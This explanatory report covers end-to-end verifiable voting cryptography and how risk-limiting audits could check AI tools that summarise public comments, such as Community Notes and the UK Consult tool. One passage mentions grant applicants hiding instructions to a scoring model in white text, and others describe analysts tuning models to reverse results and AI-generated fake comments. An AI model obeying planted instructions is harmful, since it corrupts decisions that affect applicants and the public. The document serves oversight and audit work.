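A dishonest voter could encrypt 100 instead of 1, or −50 for a candidate she dislikes. To prevent this, each ballot carries zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), Helios requires a proof that each encrypted number is 0 or 1, and another that their sum is 0 or 1, so that nobody can vote for two candidates.

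Voter 2's pair, (16, 4), contains a 0 if its two numbers are 2^r and 18^r for the same r. Her computer can prove this without revealing that r is 4:

1. It picks another random number, say 2, and publishes 2², which is 4, and 18², which leaves 2.
2. It receives a random challenge, say 3.
3. It answers with 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, which shortens to 3 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. Anyone can check that 2³ and 4 × 16³ leave the same remainder, 8, and that 18³ and 2 × 4³ both leave 13.

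The random number chosen in the first step hides r. If the pair contained anything other than 0, at most one possible challenge would have a valid answer, and a real election has so many possible challenges that getting that one is very unlikely.

To prove that a vote is 0 or 1 without revealing which, the computer gives one proof that it is 0 and another that it is 1. One of them has to be fake. The computer can easily fake a proof if it knows the challenge in advance, by picking the answer first and working backwards. It may choose one of the two challenges, but the two must add up to a number it can't control, so it can fake one proof but not both. Observers can't tell which is genuine. In practice the software calculates that number from a digital fingerprint of everything published so far, so nobody has to be online to send a challenge.

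### Shuffling encrypted ballots

A mix-net is a chain of servers that shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots so that trustees can decrypt them one by one without linking them to voters. To re-encrypt a ballot, a server multiplies its pair by an encryption of 0. Multiplying voter 1's pair, (8, 3), by (4, 2) gives (9, 6), which looks unrelated but still encrypts a 1. As long as one server keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can trace a decrypted ballot back through the chain.

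A server could also swap real ballots for false ones, so it has to prove that its output contains the same votes as its input. In a simple version of this proof, the server shuffles the same input a second time and publishes the result. A coin toss then determines whether it must reveal how the input became the second list or how the second list became the output. Neither answer alone reveals how the input became the output. If the server changed a vote, at least one of the two links is false, so the server has at most a 50% chance of passing. The chance of passing 40 repetitions is below one in a trillion. Newer proofs need much less data.

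### Why IRV is harder to count in secret

In *Shuffle-Sum*, Benaloh, Moran and colleagues (2009) note that homomorphic tallying works only for rules that depend on sums of individual votes, which are the rules that precincts can count easily. Under Borda, the voter encrypts the points she gives each candidate, and under a Condorcet method she encrypts a matrix of her pairwise preferences. *Verifiable homomorphic tallying for the schulze vote counting scheme* uses the pairwise approach and reveals only the final tally.

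*Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) uses secret sharing to reduce the computation needed for pairwise rules. A voter splits each entry of her matrix into random numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of several talliers. The talliers can find the winner together, but none of them can read a ballot alone.

IRV needs many more totals, so verifiable systems have usually put ranked ballots through a mix-net and decrypted every one. This publishes all the rankings and lets vote buyers look for ones distinctive enough to identify a voter, which is a serious problem in Australian Senate elections with about 70 candidates.

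Shuffle-Sum combines the two techniques to count STV without revealing any ranking. Each ballot lists the candidates in a fixed order with an encrypted rank beside each name. To count first choices, the trustees do the following for every ballot:

1. They encrypt the names and shuffle the candidates.
2. They decrypt the ranks, which nobody can now match to names.
3. They attach an encrypted 1 to the first rank and an encrypted 0 to the others.
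4. They encrypt the ranks again, reshuffle the candidates and decrypt the names.

Every candidate now has an encrypted 1 or 0 on each ballot, and the trustees can add these up and decrypt the totals. After an elimination, they subtract 1 from the encrypted rank of each candidate ranked below the eliminated one. On a ballot ranked D, B, A, C, removing B moves A up to second and C to third, but nobody can see which ballots changed. The trustees can also multiply the encrypted votes by a transfer value, which earlier systems for hiding rankings could not do efficiently.

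Publishing each round's totals can still help a vote buyer. If candidate A gains no votes when a minor candidate is eliminated, no ballot passed from that candidate to A. Benaloh and colleagues estimate that a coercer in a large Australian state could give about 1,000 voters different pairs of hopeless candidates to rank first and then check nearly half of them. They therefore designed a version that hides the running totals and proves that one encrypted total is smaller than another.

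They tested this version, with a faster way of handling eliminations, on some of the votes from a state election in Victoria. They estimate that counting the whole election, which had about 3 million voters, would take a home computer about 10,000 hours and produce about 400 gigabytes of proofs. Five servers with four processor cores each could do it in about 500 hours. But the test used a single authority that could read every vote, so it would have kept votes secret from the public but not from officials.

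### Faster counts with few candidates

Tally-hiding systems publish the winner and keep the totals secret. *Extending the Tally-Hiding Ordinos System* (Hertel, Huber and colleagues, 2021) does this for IRV by treating every possible ranking as a separate choice. With five candidates, a ballot has 120 encrypted numbers, with a 1 for the voter's ranking and 0s for the rest. The trustees add up the ballots and run the eliminations on the encrypted totals. This took 6 minutes with three candidates, 18 minutes with four and almost five and a half hours with five. The number of voters hardly affects the time, because the eliminations use only the totals.

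Pairwise rules can be slow too. The Schulze method took more than two hours with five candidates and over nine days with 20, although a plain search for a Condorcet winner was much faster.

*Kryvos* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) saves time by letting the talliers see the totals. The talliers publish only the result and a short proof that it is correct. On votes from the 2015 New South Wales election, making that proof took 30 seconds for Albury, which had five candidates, and 177 seconds for Auburn, which had six. An earlier system took 2 hours for Albury and 15 hours for Auburn.

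The limit is now how fast the voter's own computer can prove that a vote is valid. With six candidates and partial rankings allowed, there are 1,957 possible ballots, and proving that a vote is one of them takes nearly three minutes on one processor core, or about one minute if three or four cores share the work. A seventh candidate would raise the number of possible ballots to 13,700 and the single-core time to about 20 minutes. In principle, voters could instead encrypt their entries in IRV's minimum summary, which has 192 numbers for six candidates, but proving that the entries describe a single ranking would be more complicated.

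Kryvos gives up some secrecy for speed. The talliers learn how many voters chose each ranking, so a vote buyer who bribed one of them could still look for signatures. *A toolbox for verifiable tally-hiding e-voting systems* (Cortier, Gaudry and Yang, 2021) proposes methods for STV, Condorcet and D'Hondt that reveal only the result, and it reports flaws or leaks in several earlier systems. *Camel* (2023) presents an IRV system that needs no tallying authorities. None of these methods has a demonstrated running time for an IRV contest with ten candidates, let alone a Senate election.

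### What happened when people used these systems

Helios 2.0 failed to keep votes secret. *D4.3 Results on a real life case study* (Cortier and Kremer, 2012) describes an attack and a fix. A dishonest voter could copy someone else's encrypted ballot and cast it as her own. In an election with three voters, the copied choice gets at least two votes, so the result reveals how the victim voted. All three checks would still succeed, since the count is correct.

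Belenios, a French system based on Helios, divides the work between a server that collects ballots and a separate authority that issues voting credentials, so neither can add votes alone. Microsoft's ElectionGuard is a free toolkit that manufacturers can build into polling-place equipment. Officials in Fulton, Wisconsin, tried it in 2020 alongside paper ballots, which remained the official record.

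The Australian state of Victoria developed the vVote voting system for its 2014 election. Voters could check their own ballots, and anyone could check the list of decrypted votes. But officials combined these votes with ordinary paper ballots, which didn't allow these checks. *vVote* (2014) acknowledges that the public therefore couldn't verify the announced result from beginning to end.

In March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a proof can pass every check and still be false. They examined the mix-net in Swiss Post's internet voting system, developed by Scytl. Its shuffle proof relied on commitments, which are supposed to fix a hidden number so that nobody can change it later. Suppose a server commits to a vote m by publishing 2^r × 9^m, again keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. With r = 3 and m = 1, it publishes 3. Anyone who knows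 that 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9 can also get 3 from r = 8 and m = 0, and so claim that the hidden vote was 0. In the Swiss software, an authority that knew such a relationship could alter votes and still produce a valid-looking proof. The researchers soon found another error, in the proof of decryption.

The researchers found the flaws because Swiss Post had opened its code to outside review. But a member of the public who ran the official checking software would have seen nothing wrong. Kryvos has a similar weakness because its proofs can be trusted only if its setup file was generated honestly. Several organisations can create the file together so that no single one can forge proofs.

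The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which uses Helios for its own elections, was unable to decrypt the totals of an election in 2025. Decryption required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee had lost his part. According to heise online's *WTF*, members had been voting for a month to fill seven positions, and the association had to start again. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the IACR would switch to a system in which any two of three parts are enough.

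If each of three trustees has a 1% chance of losing a key, a count that needs all three keys will fail about 3% of the time. Requiring only two of the three lowers that to about 0.03%, but it also allows two dishonest trustees to decrypt individual ballots.

### Encrypted counts and paper audits

| | Risk-limiting audit | End-to-end verifiable count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people check | A random sample of paper ballots | Voters check their own ballots, and anyone can check the whole count |
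| What a wrong outcome requires | An unlucky sample, or bad paper records | Altered votes that nobody challenges, false voters or a flawed proof |
| What secrecy depends on | Nobody can link a ballot to a voter | Too few dishonest trustees to decrypt ballots, and secure encryption |
| What officials can do if the check fails | Count all the paper by hand | Often only hold the election again |

The encrypted count is stronger for checking the arithmetic, because it covers every ballot on the list and a narrow margin makes no difference. It also works for any contest, not just the few that auditors choose to sample. But most voters can't follow the mathematics, so they have to trust experts to find errors like the Swiss one. A future quantum computer could also break ElGamal and reveal votes from encrypted ballots published today.

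The larger weakness is how to recover when an election doesn't verify, which Bernhard and colleagues list as an open problem. Polling places can avoid this problem by keeping a paper ballot for every encrypted one, so that officials can also run a risk-limiting audit and count the paper by hand if necessary.

Internet voting lacks that paper, which is one reason many election-security researchers reject it for public office even when the system is end-to-end verifiable. Malicious software on a voter's phone can read her vote before the phone encrypts it, and an attacker can reach thousands of phones from another country. If a voter reports that her phone changed her choice, officials often can't tell whether she is right, which is also a problem with touchscreens. A relative or employer can also watch her as she votes. Cortier and Kremer describe Helios as suitable only where there is little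 risk of coercion.

Supporters reply that postal voting exposes people to coercion too, and that citizens abroad and some disabled voters may have no practical alternative. Estonia lets people vote again, online or on paper, and counts only the last vote, so a coerced voter may be able to replace that vote later. If voters can check their votes on a second device, an attacker must also control that device or hope that few people check.

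These replies are strongest for small groups who would otherwise vote by post or not at all, and much weaker for a close national election held mainly online. If hundreds of voters reported altered ballots and the margin was smaller than the number of reports, officials would have no independent record to determine the winner.

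## What would an audit of an AI system that aggregates public input require?

Risk-limiting audits can be used for more than votes. Karov and Naor (2023) define them in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* for any set of possible ballots, any set of outcomes and any rule that determines the outcome from the ballots. They apply the definition to a census that determines how many seats each region gets. Households take the place of ballots, and an independent second survey of a random sample takes the place of the paper record. The audit reports the risk at which it can approve the census instead of ending with a full recount.

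An AI system that reads public comments is harder to audit than an election, because people can disagree about what a comment means. The comparison below is inferred from election methods and is not an established standard for AI systems.

### From ballots to comments

Suppose a government agency asks the public about a proposed rule and uses a language model to report what people think. The work has five steps.

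| Step | What the agency should keep | Election counterpart | Where the comparison breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting inputs | Each submission as it arrived, and a numbered list of them all | Paper ballots and ballot manifest | There is no register of voters, and one person can write many times |
| Removing duplicates and fakes | Every removed item and the reason | Checks on who may vote | Whether a form letter from 1,000 people counts once or 1,000 times is a policy choice |
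| Reading each input | The model's label or score for each one | Cast vote records (CVRs) | Careful readers can disagree about a text |
| Combining the readings | The rule and the totals | Tally | The software may have no fixed rule |
| Writing a conclusion | A claim that the originals could prove false | Outcome | A page of prose can make many claims, some too vague to test |

Even the number of inputs can be wrong. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, let anyone who attached a file to a comment claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this and saw one count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the agency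 had posted only 164,654. Some agencies still post one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so an outsider who samples only the posted comments can miss most of the submissions.

Removing duplicates also makes totals harder to combine. If two offices receive the same letter and each counts it once, adding their totals counts it twice. To count distinct letters, someone has to compare the letters themselves.

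Reading a comment can't show whether the named person wrote it. In 2025, the company CiviClick used its AI-powered platform to generate more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. When staff at the air regulator contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they had not written to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Contacting senders at random would also show how common false names were. If 5% of names were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false name, although some people never reply.

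Public comments usually aren't secret, so an agency can publish each one beside the model's label, and commenters can check whether the label matches what they meant. Election offices can't offer voters such a simple check because ballots are secret.

### What the auditors need

Applied to public comments, the conditions for a risk-limiting audit become six requirements:

- Retained originals: the agency keeps every submission, including those it discarded. If it keeps only cleaned text or summaries, auditors can only compare the software with its own output.
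- A commitment before sampling: the agency publishes a digital fingerprint of the list of inputs and of the label on each one, so that staff can't later correct only the sampled labels.
- A stated combining rule: the agency fixes in advance how labels become a result. If it could choose later, it could count each letter-writing campaign once or a thousand times, whichever suited it.
- A defined outcome that can be wrong: the conclusion includes a claim that human readers could refute from the originals, and the agency publishes the instructions those readers will follow.
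- Random sampling by an outsider: nobody at the agency can predict or choose the sample.
- A remedy with force: the agency has to correct or withdraw its claim if the audit doesn't support it.

The agency can make this commitment without exposing private comments. The software can compute a fingerprint for each record, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until only one fingerprint is left. For two million records, this takes 21 rounds. The agency publishes the last fingerprint, and can later prove that a sampled record was in the file by revealing that record and 21 fingerprints.

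*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes similar records for grant applications. A signed file links the fingerprint of the original application to those of the cleaned text, the model and the scoring instructions, and to the model's output. The file covers both versions of the text because an applicant can hide instructions to the model, for example in white text on a white page. The software removes such text and records what it removed, so an auditor can see whether the cleaning also changed what the applicant wrote. Bicakci would keep the scoring instructions from applicants so that they can't tailor their applications to the model, but a count of opinions has less need for that secrecy.

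Auditors who sample comments at random cannot pick them by the label the model gave them. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used a model to code survey answers, notes that selecting cases by the model's label can inflate the agreement between the model and human readers.

The outcome is difficult to define for US rulemaking. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. It focuses more on the substance of distinct arguments. An agency could therefore claim to have found every serious argument, but a random sample of comments is a poor test of that claim. If only 20 of two million comments make a certain argument, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

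Courts are one possible remedy, since they can set aside arbitrary rules. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, writes that they often examine a rule closely for factual and logical errors. But a court reviews the finished rule, perhaps long after the count. The counterpart of a full hand count would be for people to read every comment, which would take about 16,700 hours for two million comments at 30 seconds each. An agency that can't do this would have to agree beforehand to withdraw its claim if the sample failed to support it.

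### Two million comments

In a hypothetical consultation, an agency uses a model to label comments on a proposal. The model labels 1,080,000 comments "for" and 920,000 "against", or 54% to 46%. The agency announces that more comments support the proposal than oppose it. The lead is 160,000 comments, a diluted margin of 8%.

At a 5% risk limit, the comparison formula used for ballots requires a sample of 77 comments if human readers agree with every label. Each "against" comment that the model labelled "for" would add about 84 comments to the sample.

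Human readers will rarely agree with every label, because text is much harder to interpret than a mark on a ballot. When two people sorted research papers for *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), they agreed on 86.4% of papers with three categories and 65.9% with 22.

Suppose one person reads the sample and disagrees with the model on 10% of comments, equally often in each direction. With the usual inflation factor γ, the audit would tend towards reading every comment, even though the errors cancel out and the announced result is right. If auditors expected this and raised γ to 2.8, they would need to read about 400 comments on average. If there were no errors, raising γ to 2.8 would increase the sample from 77 comments to 209. Ballot polling, which ignores the model's labels, would require about 940.

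But another reader might reach a different result. Karov and Naor's definition assumes that each ballot has one true content, which isn't true of a comment that readers interpret differently. If two readers would disagree on 10% of all comments, 200,000 comments have no agreed reading, which is more than the announced lead. Suppose the model labelled 54% of these disputed comments "for", the same share as in the rest, and labelled every other comment correctly. Then 972,000 comments are clearly for the proposal and 828,000 clearly against.

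The result now depends on the agency's rule for disputed comments. If they count as neither, "for" still leads by 144,000, and an audit with the usual γ would need about 140 comments, each read by two people. If they all count as "against", then "against" leads by 56,000. With disputed comments counted as neither, the agency could correctly report that more comments support the proposal than oppose it, but not that most comments support it, because only 48.6% clearly do.

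### Errors that lean one way

A model's accuracy on individual comments doesn't determine whether it produces the right winner, because many errors can cancel out if they are balanced, while fewer errors can change the result if they favor one option.

| What the model misreads | Correct labels | Reported "for" | True "for" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| 10% of the comments on each side | 90% | 54% | 55% |
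| 10% of the "against" comments only | 94.9% | 54% | 48.9% |

Sarcasm could cause one-sided errors, because opponents may write mock praise that a model takes literally. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) found that one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, labelled only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts correctly. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the reference labels. But three larger models had set those labels, and the test left out posts on which they disagreed.

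In the third case, about 5% of the sampled comments would be "against" comments labelled "for". A sample of 77 would have less than a 2% chance of containing none of these, and the audit would have at least a 95% chance of leading to a full reading.

Using a second model as the auditor would remove much of this protection, because the two models could make the same mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that models' labels agreed more with each other (kappa 0.67 to 0.80) than with those of human coders (0.46 to 0.52). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. People can share a bias too, and *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) warns that close agreement between human coders doesn't prove them right.

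An agency could also produce one-sided errors on purpose, by trying different models and instructions until it liked the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies. By choosing among models and reworded instructions, they could reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases. Even without trying to cheat, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. These rates are for regression results, so they don't transfer directly to a count of comments.

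In a risk-limiting audit, human readers check the committed labels regardless of how the agency produced them, so the audit doesn't need to find out how many instructions the agency tried.

The sample can also correct the total. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes methods that use a human-labelled subset to adjust estimates from machine labels. If people read 2,000 random comments and found that 5.1% were "against" comments that the model had labelled "for", with no errors the other way, they could lower the estimate from 54% to 48.9%, with a margin of error of about one point. That would be enough evidence to withdraw the claim without reading all two million comments.

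### Results that can't be added up

A count of labels is summable, so anyone can add up the "for" and "against" totals that each office publishes. If the label for every comment is published, outsiders can also check each office's totals.

Clustering software, which sorts comments into groups of similar opinions, doesn't have this property. Suppose it scores each comment from 0 to 10 and splits all the comments into two groups, so that each comment is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. One office reports only that it has three comments with an average score of 5. Elsewhere, ten comments score 0 and ten score 10.

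If the three scores are 4, 4 and 7, two comments join the low group and one joins the high group, so the low group is larger by 12 to 11. If the scores are 2, 6 and 7, the high group is larger by 12 to 11. The office's report is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which opinion is more common. As with IRV, the boundary between the groups depends on everyone's inputs. Outsiders could repeat the clustering if they had every score, the program and any random starting values.

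A reward model is less like a tally. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers many times, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so training two models on separate halves of the data and adding their numbers doesn't generally produce the same model as training on all the data. An outsider with the data, code and settings could repeat the training, but it's unclear what result would count as wrong unless the developer had first stated a testable claim about the model.

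*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that free-text summaries by language models are sensitive to input order and under-represent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) also found the bias against minorities, using 3,000 opinions from 300 people on each of ten questions. Because order matters, summarizing each office's comments and then summarizing the summaries may not give the same text as summarizing all the comments together. An agency can still make parts of a summary checkable by including claims about how comments were labeled, such as "more people mentioned cost than safety," which auditors can test. Auditors would learn little from checking "people expressed a range of concerns," because it would be true of almost any consultation.

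### Proving that the stated model ran

The zero-knowledge proofs that check encrypted votes can also check a model's computation. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's internal numbers and then proves that this model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing those numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes from milliseconds to seconds. Producing one takes far longer, because the proof must cover every intermediate value in the computation.

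*ZKTorch* (2025) reported that proving a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters (internal numbers) could take hundreds of hours with some methods. Newer systems are much faster. The table below also draws on *DiFR* (2025), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

| Parameters | Task | Proving time or speed | Source |
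| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | One token | 44 minutes | *DiFR* |
| 7 billion | One complete run | 6.5 minutes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| 13 billion | Reading 2,048 tokens | 13.4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| 13 billion | Main operations in reading 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 270 million | Writing text | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Xia and colleagues |
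| 31 billion | Writing text | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues, from a company's blog |

The systems ran on different hardware with different security settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The last figure comes from the company that sells the system and has not been peer reviewed. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated such proofs as still needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

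Labelling a comment mostly involves reading. If each comment and its instructions filled 2,048 tokens, proving two million labels at 13.4 minutes each would take one graphics processor about 51 years. Proving only the 77 in the audit sample would take about 17 hours. Xia and colleagues report that proving one training step takes two to four minutes for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 10,000 steps would take about four weeks, longer than proving the sampled labels.

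Some researchers reduce the work of proving a computation by sampling its steps. In *PrivaDE* (2025), the operator commits to the inputs and all the intermediate values, then proves only a random selection of steps, which gives a chosen chance of detecting errors, such as 80% to 95%. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds. Alternatively, hardware can sign a record of the software it ran, as in Bicakci's design, but this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

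If the model is public, outsiders may not need any of these methods. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that users who have a model's internal numbers can rerun it and check the response. Relabelling two million short comments would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most, based on Haman's estimate of a few dollars per 50,000 posts. Repeated runs can differ slightly, so the agency would have to state how large a difference it accepts.

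All these methods check less than an audit by human readers does. Bicakci says that his signed records don't certify that the model made a good decision. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't certify that either. In the consultation where the model misread one "against" comment in ten, all two million proofs could be valid and the announced winner would still be wrong.

Proofs add little to a count of opinions if the originals are kept. Human readers who check a random sample will probably detect a wrong result, whether it came from the wrong model, altered labels or honest misreading. Rivest argues similarly for verifying election results instead of voting systems. Proofs are more useful when a decision concerns one person. An audit showing that most other scores were right doesn't help an applicant whose grant proposal received a low score, but a proof could show her that the agency used the same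 model and instructions for her proposal as for everyone else's.

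## How checkable are the AI systems that now aggregate public input?

X (formerly Twitter) publishes enough about Community Notes for outsiders to repeat the whole count. Governments that use language models to read consultation responses mostly publish tests of the software instead, which are weak evidence that a particular announced result was right.

### Community Notes

Users of Community Notes write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and software decides which notes everyone sees. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the formula it uses to model each rating:

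rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is the same for all ratings, h is the rater's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i is how helpful the note is. The numbers f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so f × g is positive when they are on the same side. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, with a penalty for large values. X displays a note if i is at least 0.4.

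Suppose μ is 0.4, h is 0 for every rater, and f is 1 for raters on one side and −1 for those on the other. For note P, 900 raters from the first side choose "helpful" and 100 from the second choose "not helpful". Ignoring the penalty, the formula fits these ratings exactly with i = 0.1 and g = 0.5. Note Q gets an average rating of 0.9 from each side, which gives i = 0.5 and g = 0. Both notes have an average rating of 0.9, but X displays only note Q.

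A note's rating totals therefore don't determine whether it appears. That also depends on who rated the note, and the software estimates each rater's f from her ratings of other notes. The rule is reproducible, but nobody can apply it by adding up each note's totals.

Community Notes is complex partly because it is open. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers explains that they could not simply add up votes, because the system had to resist manipulation even though its data and code were public.

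According to X's *Open-source code*, anyone who runs the public code on the public data will get the same Community Notes decisions as X. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) ran the code on about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, but say in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that they can't fully reproduce the timing of X's updates or any undocumented rules.

They then removed the most active raters and ran the count again. Without the top 10, 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 notes rated helpful lost that status. Without the top 10,000, about 0.8% of raters, only 69% of the notes rated not helpful in at least one of the two runs were rated not helpful in both.

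This shows that many decisions are close, like an election with a narrow margin. It doesn't prove that X displayed the wrong notes, because the removed ratings were valid. The experiment also let notes of any age change status, whereas X normally stops rescoring them after 14 days.

### What rerunning Community Notes can't detect

A rerun takes the ratings as given, so it can't show whether they were honest. Since September 2022, users have had to rate notes in line with the final decisions often enough before they can write their own. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after this change. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

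They interpret this as minority raters moving towards the expected result. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, so the new rule may not be the only cause. But if raters do try to predict the consensus, anyone who reruns the code will reproduce a consensus that the rule helped to create.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the code on simulated ratings, for which the researchers knew how helpful each note really was. Nudo and colleagues cite its finding that even a small minority of bad actors can suppress reliable information. Real notes come with no such record of their true helpfulness to check the results against. Outsiders also can't tell from the file alone whether each account belongs to a different person.

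According to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), Meta reportedly admitted more than 250,000 contributors to its programme, and TikTok claimed that 80,000 had qualified for its own. Neither company publishes contributor data comparable to X's, so researchers can't verify how much these people contribute.

Even X keeps some software private. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the company withholds the systems its main feed uses to predict whether a post will break the rules, so that spammers can't use them to avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a spam filter. It is weaker when the filter is part of a system that claims to report what people think, because outsiders then can't check whether it removed genuine opinions.

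### Consult and its human reviewers

The UK government's Consult tool uses a language model to list the themes in consultation responses. Staff edit the list, and the model then marks which themes each response mentions. The model is GPT-4o and the code is public, according to *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025.

Once staff have fixed the list of themes, the counts for each theme are summable, like any count of labels, but two offices that generated separate lists could not combine their totals.

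*Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) tests Consult, an AI tool that marks the themes in consultation responses. The government team that builds the tool also ran the evaluation, which covers a consultation on disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to its 17 questions. The team measured agreement between Consult and the reviewers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when Consult misses themes or adds extra ones. If Consult marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, the score for that response is 0.8.

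Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The team concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

The comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer saw its labels first and changed only those they disagreed with. If two reviewers each change a random 10% of the labels, each agrees with Consult 90% of the time, but they agree with each other only about 81% of the time. The median review took 19 seconds, and Consult would come out ahead even if its labels were poor and the reviewers accepted most of them out of haste.

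The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's own tool scored 0.75 against labels that people had assigned independently, and 0.93 when reviewers started from the tool's labels. The two tests used different questions, so the reviewers' starting point may not explain the whole gap.

| Tool and test | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | Tool against people | People against each other |
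| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | |
| Consult, water industry | | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport tool, 11 questions | No | 0.75 | |
| Transport tool, 7 questions in live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | |

The Scottish figure comes from French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*. The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

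DSIT's record describes an earlier, much smaller test in which a senior adviser decided the correct themes for 200 responses to each of three questions. Consult matched her themes exactly 62% of the time. Two policy advisers matched them exactly 70% to 73% of the time, but agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

Consult's score can also change sharply between reviews. On responses from a campaign website about the benefit changes, it scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later review of responses to the same questions, it scored 0.86. The evaluation calls these results encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. An audit would need to find out whether the themes, the reviewers or the responses had changed.

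The order of the themes often matters more to policymakers than exact counts. When the Incubator for AI compared Consult's ranking of common themes with the reviewers' ranking, a theme's position differed by half a place on average and never by more than three places. This is good evidence that small disagreements don't change the main message, but it is weaker because the reviewers' ranking also started from Consult's labels.

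Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, which suggests that Consult tends to leave themes out. If an official used its labels to report that 30% of people had mentioned a problem, the true figure would probably be higher.

### How an agreement rate can mislead

Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). At 19 seconds each, experts could check about 4,200 responses in that time.

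Think Digital Partners reports that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But The London Weekly describes the 83% as agreement with "one or both" teams, which gave Consult two chances to match. A third human team that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time if the matches were independent. The F1 scores for the same consultation, 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against 0.74 for the human teams, suggest a much smaller advantage.

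All these evaluations test whether the software works well enough to use. To verify a particular result, as Rivest advised for elections, reviewers would have to label a new random sample of responses, drawn after the consultation closes, without seeing the tool's labels. The Incubator for AI came close when it checked another 200 responses to each question after the benefits consultation closed, but its reviewers still assessed Consult's labels.

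The Department for Transport would require less checking. It recommends that staff always review the list of themes, but treats a formal review of the labels on individual responses as optional because its tool performed well. That saves time, but many results would be announced without their own test.

### Removed submissions and missing counts

Removing fake submissions can matter more than labelling the rest. A 2023 UK consultation on vaping received 118,756 submissions, and officials excluded 90,835 of them as machine-generated, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. The excluded submissions came at high frequency from a small group of internet addresses and had heavily duplicated wording. All but two of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

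Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. Support would have been about 19% if officials had counted every submission. The evidence for excluding these entries seems strong, but an outsider given only the remaining responses could not check it. Officials would have good reason to keep people's internet addresses private, so an independent auditor would have to examine them confidentially.

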